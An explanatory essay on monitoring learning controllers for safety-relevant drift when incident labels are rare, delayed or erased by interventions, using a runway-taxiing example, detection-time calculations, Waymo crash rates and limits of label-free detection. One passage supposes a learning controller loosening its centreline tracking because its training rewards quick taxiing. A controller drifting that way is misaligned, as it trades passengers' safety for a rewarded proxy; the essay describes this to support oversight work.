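# Detecting safety-relevant drift without timely ground-truth labels

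## What is safety-relevant drift, and why are the labels missing?

A controller repeatedly measures a process and acts on it. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. Most controllers follow a rule that their designers fixed before delivery, but a learning controller changes its rule while in use, for instance by adjusting the weights of a neural network as new measurements come in. Safety-relevant drift is a change in a controller, or in the conditions around it, that raises the chance of harm. It may start long before any accident, and counting accidents is a poor way to detect it because they are few and the record of them is incomplete.

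The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, and wants different safety assurance methods for each. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's concern that a learning system may adapt in a way that degrades its performance and weakens its original safety profile. Fixed systems are also subject to drift, because their surroundings and the settings people give them change.

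A controller also differs from a system that only predicts. A weather forecast has no effect on the weather, but a controller's actions help determine what it observes next, as Read and Žliobaitė (2022) point out in *Learning from Data Streams*. For example, a self-driving car that takes another street changes the data its sensors receive.

### The taxiing controller

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe a system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline while it taxis. A deep neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensor data, and a conventional controller uses that estimate to steer. The controller must keep the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and the angle between its heading and the runway's, within set bounds. The system is meant to prevent runway excursions, in which the aircraft leaves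 the side of the runway. Their example target is at most one excursion in a million taxi operations.

Several safeguards, called safety barriers, are meant to keep a bad position estimate from leading to an excursion. One disengages the neural network when the aircraft's position deviates too far. If the aircraft still goes beyond the permitted distance from the centreline, emergency braking is available.

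A label is the true outcome needed to judge a prediction or an action. For the neural network alone, the label is the aircraft's true position, which an independent and more accurate measurement could supply. For the safety of the whole system, the label is whether an excursion followed. An estimate that is a metre off does no harm in the middle of a wide runway, but the same error might cause harm near the edge with a barrier out of action. Position error is therefore only a proxy signal for safety, meaning a frequent and promptly observed quantity that stands in for a rare or late safety outcome.

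### Virtual drift, real drift and harmful shift

X is the input to a system and Y is the outcome. For the taxiing controller, X might include the camera image, the weather and the state of the runway, and Y is whether an excursion occurs. P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome given the input. Their product, P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X), describes how often each combination of input and outcome occurs, so any change in it must come from a change in P(X), P(Y|X) or both. In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) trace such changes to the observed process, its environment, or the sensors that record it.

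Virtual drift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, when a driver moves from a dry region to a rainy one, wet bends become common, but the chance of skidding on a given wet bend at a given speed doesn't change. The move makes little difference to someone with years of practice in the rain, but a driver who has handled only a few wet bends is in more danger, because a weakness that rarely mattered now matters every week. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, call the machine-learning version of this "zoom-in" virtual drift, where the inputs concentrate in a region where the model had seen few examples and had learned only a rough approximation. They call the drift "expansionary" when the inputs move into a region the model has never seen.

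Real drift is a change in P(Y|X), whether or not the inputs change. For example, when brake pads wear down, the same pressure on the pedal takes longer to stop the car, so a collision is more likely on the same road, at the same speed and with the same gap to the car ahead. Fitting new pads also changes P(Y|X), so it is real drift too, but it makes the car safer.

Neither name, then, settles whether anyone should worry. What matters for safety is the overall risk, which adds up the risk in each situation, weighted by how often that situation occurs:

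risk = sum over all x of P(x) × P(harm | x)

The two kinds of drift can raise the taxiing controller's risk by similar amounts, as some invented figures show. Suppose the risk of an excursion is 0.5 in a million in good conditions and 5 in a million on a wet runway at dusk. If one operation in ten is wet and at dusk, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95 in a million, just inside the target. If a timetable change raises that share to one in five, the risk becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 in a million, which exceeds the target even though the aircraft and its controller haven't changed. If the share instead stays at one in ten but the risk on a wet runway at dusk doubles, perhaps because a barrier has weakened, the overall risk becomes 1.45 in a million. Studying the inputs alone could not reveal this second kind of drift, because the mix of inputs stays the same.

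Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that alarms should separate harmful shifts from benign ones, and leave the kind of shift aside. Under their definition a shift is harmful when

risk in service > risk at the start + tolerance,

where someone has to choose the tolerance in advance. A fixed ceiling can replace the right-hand side, and the target of one excursion in a million is a ceiling of this sort. Part of their case is that pure examples of one kind of shift may be hard to find. In medicine, a flu season changes how many patients are ill, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change the symptoms that the illness produces. The other part is cost: an alarm at every benign change leads to delays and to interventions that nobody needed.

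Learning controllers give another reason to ask whether a change causes harm rather than which type of drift it is. Read and Žliobaitė hold that when a self-driving car goes faster, its chance of crashing may change but the physics of its environment does not, so the environment has not drifted. If speed is one of the inputs, the change looks like virtual drift, because fast approaches have become more common. If speed is left out, the same street scene now leads to a crash more often, which is real drift. The classification depends on which variables are included in X, but crashes increase in both cases.

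### Detectors that count errors

The largest family of drift detectors tracks a model's mistakes, according to *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022). When the label for a prediction arrives, the detector records whether the prediction was right. As long as conditions hold steady, the error rate should stay level, or fall if the model is still learning. A rise that chance cannot easily explain triggers an alarm. For a model that errs on 5% of its predictions, the observed rate over 1,000 predictions has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so a reading of 8% would be very unlikely without some underlying change. The best-known methods differ mainly in how they decide when to raise an alarm. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) describes the two thresholds used by the Drift Detection Method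 (DDM). At the warning level, the system starts to store data for a possible update, and at the drift level it replaces the model. The Page-Hinkley test accumulates evidence until the total crosses a threshold, and ADWIN looks for a significant change in the mean.

Error counting responds only when performance suffers, so it ignores many harmless changes in the inputs, an advantage that Bayram and colleagues stress. But its alarm does not identify the cause. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, found that error-based detectors also raised alarms on simulated streams in which P(X) had changed but P(Y|X) had not. Oda counts these alarms as mistakes because the usual response is to retrain the model, and retraining barely helped there. Someone responsible for safety might judge these alarms less harshly, since a rise in errors can be dangerous whatever its cause.

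All of this assumes that labels arrive promptly. Cossu and colleagues explain that the usual test procedure in the field assumes the label for each input arrives before the next input does. Oda measured what happens when labels are late. His monitor, which needs labels to recognise real drift, took 1,300 samples to detect a change when labels were immediate, 2,300 when they were 1,000 samples late, and 3,300 when they were 2,000 samples late. Each sample of waiting for labels added a sample to the detection delay, which is the time or exposure between a harmful change and the alarm. A predictable delay like this is still less of a problem than labels that never arrive.

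### How labels go missing

For the taxiing controller, the main problem is that excursions are rare. The risk is near one in a million, so almost every operation is labeled "no excursion", and an error counter can't detect drift from a stream of identical labels. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, show how ordinary monitoring software can make this worse. Recall, the share of true cases that a model catches, is zero divided by zero when a recent window of data contains no true cases. Standard conventions replace this with either 0 or 1, so the displayed recall jumps even though nothing in the world has changed. If the replacement is 1, a system that has faced no dangerous cases in the window gets a perfect score.

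Late labels are a bigger problem in other fields. An excursion is obvious within seconds, but a bank may wait weeks for a customer's complaint to confirm that a card payment was fraudulent. The fraud model keeps making decisions during those weeks, and the bank can measure its accuracy only on older payments.

Interventions prevent some labels from ever existing. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so the model's refusals censor the other outcomes, as Prati and de Faria observe. The problem is more severe in control systems. When emergency braking stops an aircraft that has strayed from the centreline, or a pilot takes over, nobody finds out whether an excursion would have followed. People and safeguards step in when things look bad, so the missing cases are disproportionately the ones that would have counted against the controller. An aircraft could stray twice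 as often as it used to and still have no recorded excursions if its emergency braking nearly always works.

When labels arrive too slowly, the usual remedy is to monitor something else. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) regard direct monitoring of performance as impractical in such settings and list substitutes that need no labels, including the distributions of the inputs and of the model's predictions. Using these proxy signals assumes that drift in the proxy accompanies a loss of performance. For safety, a good proxy must meet a stricter requirement and change when, and only when, the risk of harm changes. In the invented figures above, the share of wet evenings would have been an excellent proxy for the change of timetable but useless for detecting the weakened barrier.

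### Practical drift

Some of the most dangerous drift comes from the people who run a system, who usually have good reasons for what they do. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) describes Scott Snook's theory of practical drift, the gradual departure of daily operation from the original design. Designers plan under ideal conditions, but in service some procedures prove unworkable, equipment behaves differently from the plan, and resources run short. Staff find workarounds to keep things moving, and some of these bypass the safeguards. Snook held that practical drift occurs in every system, however carefully designed.

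Denney and Pai apply the idea to the taxiing controller. Suppose an airport wants to get more aircraft through. In clear weather, on a large dry runway, it seems reasonable to let the neural network stay engaged for longer before the failover cuts in, or to permit a wider deviation from the centreline. Both changes allow states that the safety case, the documented argument for the system's safety, had ruled out. But traffic flows better and no aircraft leaves the runway, so nobody sees these states as violations. The months without incident then become a reason to loosen the next safeguard. Denney and Pai call this a trade-off, not an attempt to subvert safety, and compare it to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but is generally riskier.

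They also distinguish practical drift from drift in the operating environment, such as worse weather, because practical drift originates inside the system's boundary. In probabilistic terms, it is usually real drift, because an excursion has become more likely given the same runway and the same light. A learning controller could drift in the same way without any operator choosing it. If its training signal rewards quick taxiing and its data contain no excursions, the learning process registers no penalty for tracking the centreline more loosely.

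*The Safety Space and Practical Drift* (Baron, 2016) describes a case from aircraft maintenance. In 1991 a Continental Express flight crashed in Texas, killing everyone on board, after an outgoing maintenance shift failed to tell the incoming one that 47 screws still had to go back into the horizontal stabilizer, part of the tail. Procedures for a safe handover existed, but slack handovers had become the norm, and the airline tightened its practice only after the crash. A single accident, analyzed in hindsight, cannot show how often slack handovers end in disaster, but it does show that the earlier, uneventful handovers were weak evidence of safety. The taxiing controller in Denney and Pai's worked example has not crashed, but the danger is already real because two relaxed barriers push the estimated risk above the target, even though there may have been no excursions yet.

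## How long would incidents alone take to reveal a change?

The airport in Denney and Pai's example would have to wait a very long time for excursions to show that relaxing its barriers was a mistake, because the risk is near one in a million. Basic probability is enough to estimate the wait.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that each of n operations carries the same small chance p of an incident, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all n without one is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn). A clean record counts against any p that would have made it unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the borderline value satisfies e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. This gives the rule of three:

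upper limit on p, at 95% confidence = 3 / n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember this rule when reading about complication rates of zero (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). A surgeon who has done a new operation 100 times without a disaster can rule out only risks above about 3%.

Showing that the taxiing target of one excursion in a million is met therefore takes three million operations without an excursion. A fleet making 1,000 taxi operations a day would take just over eight years to complete them, and a single excursion during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million operations.

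Denney and Pai express the target as a safety indicator, a count with a threshold, which allows at most one excursion in a million operations. This is a reasonable way to state the target but a poor alarm. The count would stay within the threshold 41% of the time if the true risk were twice the target, and would exceed it 26% of the time if the risk were exactly on target. Separate indicators for particular conditions don't shorten the wait. If a tenth of operations take place on a wet runway at dusk, the indicator for those conditions allows one excursion in 100,000 of them. Confirming that rate takes 300,000 such operations without an excursion, which means three million airport operations in all.

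The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's finding that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they match that rate. The rule of three gives the same figure. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

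*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that, by RAND's method, it takes about 5 billion miles to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers rather than equally safe. A fleet that really was 20% safer would have about 43 deaths over that distance. Even 5 billion miles is a low estimate, because such a fleet would have only an even chance of passing the test.

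### Detecting a rise

Drift detection has a different aim, which is to notice that a rate has gone up. Suppose incidents arrive independently at a steady average rate a (a Poisson process), and the rate then rises to b. After N incidents in an exposure t, one can compare how probable that record is under each rate. The logarithm of the ratio measures the evidence for the rise:

evidence = N ln(b/a) − (b − a)t

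Each incident adds to the evidence, and each stretch of quiet operation subtracts from it. Once the rate really is b, incidents average bt, so the evidence grows on average by

b ln(b/a) − (b − a)

per unit of exposure. A monitor might sound the alarm when the record is 100 times more probable under b than under a, which means evidence of ln 100, or about 4.6. If the rate never changes, the chance of ever reaching that level is at most 1%.

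Suppose the taxiing controller's risk of an excursion doubles from one in a million operations to two in a million. Each excursion adds ln 2, or 0.69, and each million operations subtracts 1. At two excursions per million operations, the net gain is 0.386 per million, so the alarm takes about 12 million operations, or about 24 excursions. If the risk rises by only 20%, each excursion adds 0.18 and each million operations subtracts 0.2. The gains and losses nearly cancel, so the alarm takes about 245 million operations.

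| Rise in risk from one in a million | Operations before the alarm | Excursions by then | Time at 1,000 operations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 245 million | about 290 | 670 years |
| 50% | 43 million | 64 | 117 years |
| Doubling | 12 million | 24 | 33 years |
| Tenfold | 330,000 | 3 | 11 months |

Counting incidents works tolerably for detecting a sudden collapse in safety but very badly for detecting the slow decline that practical drift produces. Halving a small rise in risk roughly quadruples the time needed to detect it. In the earlier invented figures, the weakened barrier raised the risk from 0.95 to 1.45 in a million. Detecting that rise would take about 41 million operations, and 59 aircraft would have run off the side of the runway by then.

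These waits are also underestimates. The calculation assumes that the old rate is known exactly, that the size of the rise to look for is known, and that counting starts at the moment of the change. In practice, nobody knows when the change will come, so the monitor must keep restarting its tally. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, and keeping false alarms rare then requires a higher threshold and a longer wait.

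### What the largest fleets can measure

Driverless cars are now covering the distances needed to test some of these rates. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At the pace it gave earlier in the year, more than 4 million miles a week, the fleet will have passed RAND's 275 million miles in July. That mileage alone doesn't answer RAND's question, because the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths, and Waymo's published table combines deaths with serious injuries.

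Less severe crashes are frequent enough to be useful. The table below applies the evidence formula to Waymo's published rates, at 4 million miles a week.

| Outcome | Crashes per million miles | Wait to detect a doubling | Wait to detect a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 18 million miles, about a month | 370 million miles, nearly 2 years |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 41 million miles, 10 weeks | 850 million miles, 4 years |
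| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 1.2 billion miles, nearly 6 years | 25 billion miles, over 100 years |

A doubling of injury crashes in the fleet would show up within weeks. No operator could have detected a doubling that quickly in 2016. A doubling of the most serious crashes would still take years to show up. These crashes are rare partly because the fleet is safe. Waymo says its rate of serious crashes is 95% below that of human drivers on comparable streets. Because a safer system has fewer incidents, a decline in its safety takes longer to detect from incidents alone.

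Changes in where the cars drive make even the rates of frequent outcomes harder to interpret. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 0.86 per million miles in Los Angeles and 0.52 in Austin, so moving cars from Austin to Los Angeles would raise the company's overall rate through virtual drift alone. An analyst could track each city separately, but each rate would then be based on fewer miles.

### Every update changes the thing being measured

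All of these calculations add up exposure as if it came from one unchanging system, but a learning controller is designed to change. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving, which they estimate would take 30 billion miles to demonstrate. They argue that if a developer then changes a single line of the planning software, the count must start again, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new kind of failure.

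Suppose the taxiing controller updates itself monthly and performs 30,000 taxi operations between updates. If only the current version's record counts, a month without incidents supports the claim that the risk is below 3/30,000, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the target. The 12 million operations needed to detect a doubling would span 400 versions.

Discarding all earlier evidence after every update is surely too strict, since most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. Insurers face the same problem when they set premiums, and they have a standard way to give old evidence partial weight. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each software release as a sudden change in the insured risk. Its model estimates a crash rate from a general average plus adjustments for the city, the software version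 and the combination of the two. A credibility weight between 0 and 1 measures how much a city's estimate relies on its own record rather than the pooled average. With 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, the weights were between 0.12 and 0.46. Each city's own record therefore counted for less than half of its estimate, even though it combined all software versions and so held more data than any single version would provide.

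Responding to an incident can make existing evidence obsolete. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a death during testing may force a redesign, after which the data on deaths may no longer apply to the car on the road.

### Reusing earlier evidence

The main attempt to do better is conservative Bayesian inference. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believes about the failure rate before testing, and updates it as the miles come in. With few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for only two statements:

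- with probability θ, the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε;
- the rate cannot be lower than some physical floor, such as the rate of sudden tyre failures.

Many priors fit these statements. The method picks the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim under test, that the failure rate is no higher than p. For a clean record, this worst case puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate that only just breaks the claim. After n clean miles, the confidence in the claim is then

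θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to RAND's problem, with a goal 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million clean miles to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as human drivers, compared with RAND's 275 million. Going from 90% to 95% means raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, so the evidence from driving only has to about double the odds. An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million miles, more than RAND's figure. For the taxiing controller, with a goal of one excursion in 100 million, the same formula gives about 750,000 clean operations for the confident assessor and 5.2 million for the doubtful one.

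The conservative method requires many more miles when failures occur. In the case with 43 deaths, the classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative one requires 79 billion, even with the 90% prior. It also assumes that every mile carries the same independent chance of failure. The 90% needs its own justification, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple, non-learning safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means. They concede that when the learning part changes, the failures that the subsystem has to catch also change.

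For updates, Zhao and colleagues add one more belief, a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles. If φ is 1, those miles count in full and the new version needs no more. If φ is 0.99, it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. If φ is 0.8, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version's 69 million. This counterintuitive result follows from the worst case, in which the remaining 20% of belief goes to an excellent old version and an unacceptable new one. The old version's clean record is no evidence against that case. Zhao and colleagues also note that the strong prior belief that the old version meets its goal doesn't carry over directly to the new one.

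For a learning controller, φ is the weak point. Suppose each update has an independent 99% chance of doing no harm. The chance that twenty updates all do no harm is then about 82%, close to the case in which the old miles had become a burden. A more basic problem is that φ is a belief that harmful drift has not occurred. Conservative inference can work out what follows from that belief, but it doesn't test the belief, which is what a drift monitor is supposed to do.

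Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that a prior should candidly reflect all the available information rather than aim to be conservative. They warn that cautious bounds can backfire when used in later predictions or decisions. Zhao and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the worst-case prior for one measure of safety can give over-optimistic answers for another. But a candid prior still has to include an opinion about what the latest update did, and if that opinion is wrong, a record without incidents does little to correct it.

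### Experiments with late labels

When errors are common, late labels rather than rare errors limit how soon a change can be detected, and researchers can measure the effect of the delay directly. In *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (June 2026), Alencar, Cassales and colleagues ran 16 detectors on seven kinds of simulated stream, repeating each setting 30 times. Each stream had 100,000 instances, with drifts at instances 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000. In the hardest delay condition, every label arrived 10,000 instances late.

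Two error-based detectors, ADWIN and HDDM_W, each raised four alarms in the typical run on MIXED, a stream with four sudden drifts. The alarms came about 10,000 instances late on average. Almost all of this lag was the label delay, which the detectors could not reduce. Similarly, Oda's monitor took longer to find real drift by exactly the label delay. A method based on the Wilcoxon rank-sum test recorded far shorter delays, but it raised about 2,400 alarms on the same stream, so one was bound to fall soon after each drift.

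Alencar and colleagues also tested detectors with 99% of the labels permanently withheld. ADWIN and HDDM_W each raised around 350 alarms or more on the MIXED stream, and both typically missed all four drifts on the Waveform stream. These streams were artificial and had frequent errors, so the same detectors would probably perform worse when only one case in a million is an excursion.

A slow response adds to the harm from late labels, so for safety the time to an effective response matters as much as the time to the alarm. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied nearly 1.1 million transactions over 5.6 years at the bank BGL BNP Paribas. Labels there typically take 10 days to arrive, and a retrained model needs another 28 days of checks before it goes live. They compared detectors and fixed retraining schedules with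 and without these delays, and found that ignoring the delays overstated by up to 39.86% how well the detectors limited the loss of performance. They also applied the same delays to a public dataset on electricity prices, where conditions change faster. No retraining schedule beat leaving the original model alone, because each new model was out of date when it arrived.

### Outcomes that interventions erase

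*A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda et al., 2021) calls a label that never arrives "infinitely delayed". If labels go missing at random, those that arrive are a smaller but still fair sample. Interventions such as emergency braking do not censor labels at random, so the remaining sample is skewed.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a disengagement in a test car as, roughly, the safety driver taking over because the car made an unsafe decision that was going to lead to an accident. But the accident is only a guess, because the car might have braked a moment later or the other vehicle might have swerved.

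Suppose that in every million operations of the taxiing controller, 100 aircraft stray far enough to leave the runway without intervention, and emergency braking stops 99 of them, leaving one recorded excursion. Now suppose the controller deteriorates and 200 aircraft stray, but the airport has improved the brakes, which stop 199. The record still shows one excursion. In the evidence formula b equals a, so the evidence never grows, and no amount of exposure will reveal the change. Passengers are no worse off for the moment, but the system now needs emergency braking twice as often. If the brakes returned to their old performance, the excursion rate would immediately double.

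Censoring can also produce false alarms. Suppose a hospital's software flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. Only 10 flagged patients deteriorate, so the software appears to have been right 10% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. If the doctors become quicker and prevent 35 cases, its apparent success rate falls to 5%. Judging by the error count, the software would seem to have got worse, although only the treatment had changed. Software that retrained itself on these records would start to rate such patients as low risk, and might stop flagging the people who had been treated in time because of its alerts.

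Waymo's driverless miles avoid part of this problem because there is no safety driver to take over, although other road users can still brake or swerve out of the way. Where interventions do occur, the record still limits how many accidents there could have been without them. With one excursion and 99 emergency stops per million operations, there would have been between 1 excursion without braking, if every stop was unnecessary, and 100, if every stop was needed. Narrowing that range requires evidence about how the stops would have ended. Counting the stops as near misses would give a much faster signal, but only if their relationship to accidents stays the same.

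## What can unlabelled inputs reveal, and what can they never reveal?

A controller receives inputs during every operation, even when outcomes are rare, late or prevented by an intervention. The taxiing controller receives camera images, and the airport has data on the weather and light, whether or not emergency braking later activates. These data are unlabelled, meaning that they come without outcomes. They can reveal some dangerous changes quickly, but other dangerous changes can't be detected from unlabelled data, however much is collected.

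### Two parts of a change in risk

Write r(x) for the chance of harm at input x. The total risk is the sum of P(x) × r(x), so it can change because the inputs move, because r changes, or both. The change splits exactly into two sums:

change in risk = sum of r_old(x) × [P_new(x) − P_old(x)] + sum of [r_new(x) − r_old(x)] × P_new(x)

The first sum is the input part, the change that the new mix of inputs would cause if every input stayed as dangerous as before. The second is the outcome part, the change caused by a different chance of harm for the same inputs.

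In the invented figures for the taxiing controller, a new timetable raised the share of operations on a wet runway at dusk from one in ten to one in five. That added 0.45 in a million to the risk, all of it in the input part. The weakened barrier added 0.5 in a million, all of it in the outcome part. If both changes happen, the risk rises by 1.45 in a million, with 0.45 in the input part and 1.0 in the outcome part. The outcome part doubles because the weakened barrier matters in twice as many operations.

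Unlabelled data can show changes only in the input part, but they show them far sooner than incidents do. Under the evidence rule applied earlier to excursions, detecting that the share of wet evenings had doubled would take about 100 operations if the weather varied independently from one operation to the next. Real weather comes in spells, so the airport might need weeks of data. Detecting the resulting rise in risk by counting excursions would take about 50 million operations, or 136 years at 1,000 a day.

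An operator still needs r_old to calculate how a change in the inputs affects risk, and r_old must come from old labels or an engineering model. If the airport stops taxiing on wet evenings, the share changes by ten percentage points, as it did with the new timetable, but the risk falls by 0.45 in a million. A detector that measures only the distance between the old and new input distributions gives the same reading in both cases.

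The split fails where the new inputs don't overlap with the old ones. If the runway ices over for the first time, r_old has no value for ice, so asking whether ice has become more dangerous is meaningless. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that this mismatch leaves the existing measure of change in P(Y|X) ill-defined, and proposes a replacement. An alarm is still justified when the ice appears, because no earlier evidence of safety covers it.

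### Why a change in outcomes alone leaves no trace

Suppose that r changes and P(X) does not. The chance that an alarm computed from inputs goes off is the probability of getting an input record that triggers it. If input records have the same distribution before and after the change, that probability stays the same. The chance of detecting the harmful change therefore equals the false-alarm rate, and an operator could do equally well by raising alarms at random at the same rate. Longer records don't help, because the argument applies to records of any length. A more sensitive threshold doesn't help either, because it raises the detection rate and the false-alarm rate equally.

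Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a version that also covers cases where the inputs do move. Let δ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of input records, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any single event. Setting off the alarm is one such event, so

chance of detection ≤ false-alarm rate + δ

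Balanced accuracy is the average of the chance of detecting a change and the chance of staying quiet when there is none. It follows that

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + δ)

If δ is 0.1, no alarm computed from the inputs can exceed 55%. If δ is 0, the limit is 50%, the same as guessing. The bound also covers monitors that accumulate evidence over time, if δ compares whole histories of inputs. Sanderink presents the impossibility as a formal statement of what the field already knew. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) accept it as a premise in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, writing that without labels one can detect only virtual drift and mixtures of virtual and real drift.

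Because δ compares whole histories, it can capture changes in how readings follow one another. If an aircraft's steering becomes sluggish, for example, the sequence of position readings might change even though each reading keeps its old distribution. A monitor that checks readings one at a time would miss this, but one that checks sequences might detect it. Controllers provide more opportunity to detect such changes than systems that only predict, because a controller's actions influence its next measurements. A monitor can use that link by tracking errors in predicting the next state.

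A model's predictions don't get around the limit, because a fixed model computes them from the inputs. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of predictions. The same is true of confidence scores and disagreement between fixed models, which are used by methods that estimate error without labels. A learning controller does change its outputs, and engineers can find exactly where the old and new versions differ by running both on the same stored images, without labels. But they can't tell from this comparison alone which version is safer.

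Sanderink tested the bound on photographs and on share prices. In the photograph test, a second model estimated the likely error on each image, and the detector pooled those estimates over 10,000 images. The test measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen shifted case than to an unshifted one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.955 when the images had been artificially corrupted. When Sanderink changed only the labels, it was exactly 0.500, as it had to be, because identical images produce identical scores.

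The share-price test is better evidence, because nobody designed the changes. The model ranked up to 100 American shares linked to AI in a simulation using historical data from 2016 to early 2025. Pooled error estimates identified the days when the ranking worked badly barely better than guessing would, with an AUROC of about 0.55. An index that relied mainly on realised returns reached 0.72, but those returns arrived 20 trading days late.

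### Why labels alone are not enough

*On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) reports that there is no universal detector of real drift, even with labels. A detector is universal if, given enough data, it raises correct alarms with high probability whatever the distributions are. Real drift means that the outcome depends on time even after the input is known, and no test for this conditional dependence works for every distribution. The paper also reports that universal detectors do exist for drift in the inputs. This kind of drift means that the inputs depend on the time of observation, and good general tests for dependence are available.

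No two camera images are identical, so nobody can compare outcomes before and after a change at exactly the same input. Any comparison has to use similar images and rely on the assumption that they carry similar risks. Hinder and colleagues note that the problem becomes solvable under suitable restrictions, for example if the data are Gaussian. Detecting a pure change in outcomes therefore requires both labels and some assumption about how risk varies between inputs.

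### Worn brakes

In an earlier invented example, 100 aircraft in every million operations would have left the runway without emergency braking, which stopped 99 of them. Suppose the brakes now wear so that gentle braking works as before, but at full force they fade and no longer stop any of these aircraft. Nothing on the aircraft measures the wear. The risk of an excursion rises from 1 to 100 in a million.

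Here the inputs are everything the sensors record before emergency braking begins, including images, positions, headings and speeds. Their distribution has not changed, because the aircraft taxi and stray just as before. The change in risk is 99 in a million, all of it in the outcome part.

If a monitor checks these inputs once a month with a 1% false-alarm rate, its chance of an alarm is still 1% a month after the brakes wear out, so the average wait is 100 months. At 1,000 operations a day, about 300 aircraft would run off the runway in that time if nobody acted. Under the evidence rule, a simple count of excursions would trigger an alarm at the second one, after 20 days on average, which is about 150 times faster than the input monitor.

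Recording how fast an aircraft slows after the emergency brakes engage would reveal the fault the next time the brakes were needed, on average after ten days. A test stop would reveal it sooner. Both provide new information about what the brakes do, which reanalysing the original inputs could not provide.

### When real drift also disturbs the inputs

Many causes of real drift do affect something the sensors measure. If the worn brakes also lengthened ordinary stops, monitoring stopping distances could reveal the wear before any aircraft strayed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes operational changes in autonomous systems that can alter the inputs, the meaning of the labels, or both. When both change, the inputs give indirect evidence of real drift, but they don't show how the outcomes have changed.

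*Change with Delayed Labeling* (Žliobaitė, 2010) examines when a change can be detected before the labels arrive. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) cites it for the limits of the two main families of detector. Detectors that count errors are reliable only if a change in performance reliably indicates drift, while detectors that compare input distributions can find changes in P(X) but not in P(Y|X).

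An operator can therefore rely on the inputs only if the cause of the change alters some measured input whenever it raises the risk, and does so early enough for someone to act. Some practical drift at the airport meets this condition and some does not. If staff permit wider deviations from the centreline, the recorded positions spread out. A monitor of positions can detect this, so the absence of an alarm is some evidence that it isn't happening. If staff skip maintenance on the emergency brakes, the recorded positions stay the same, so the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the maintenance is being done.

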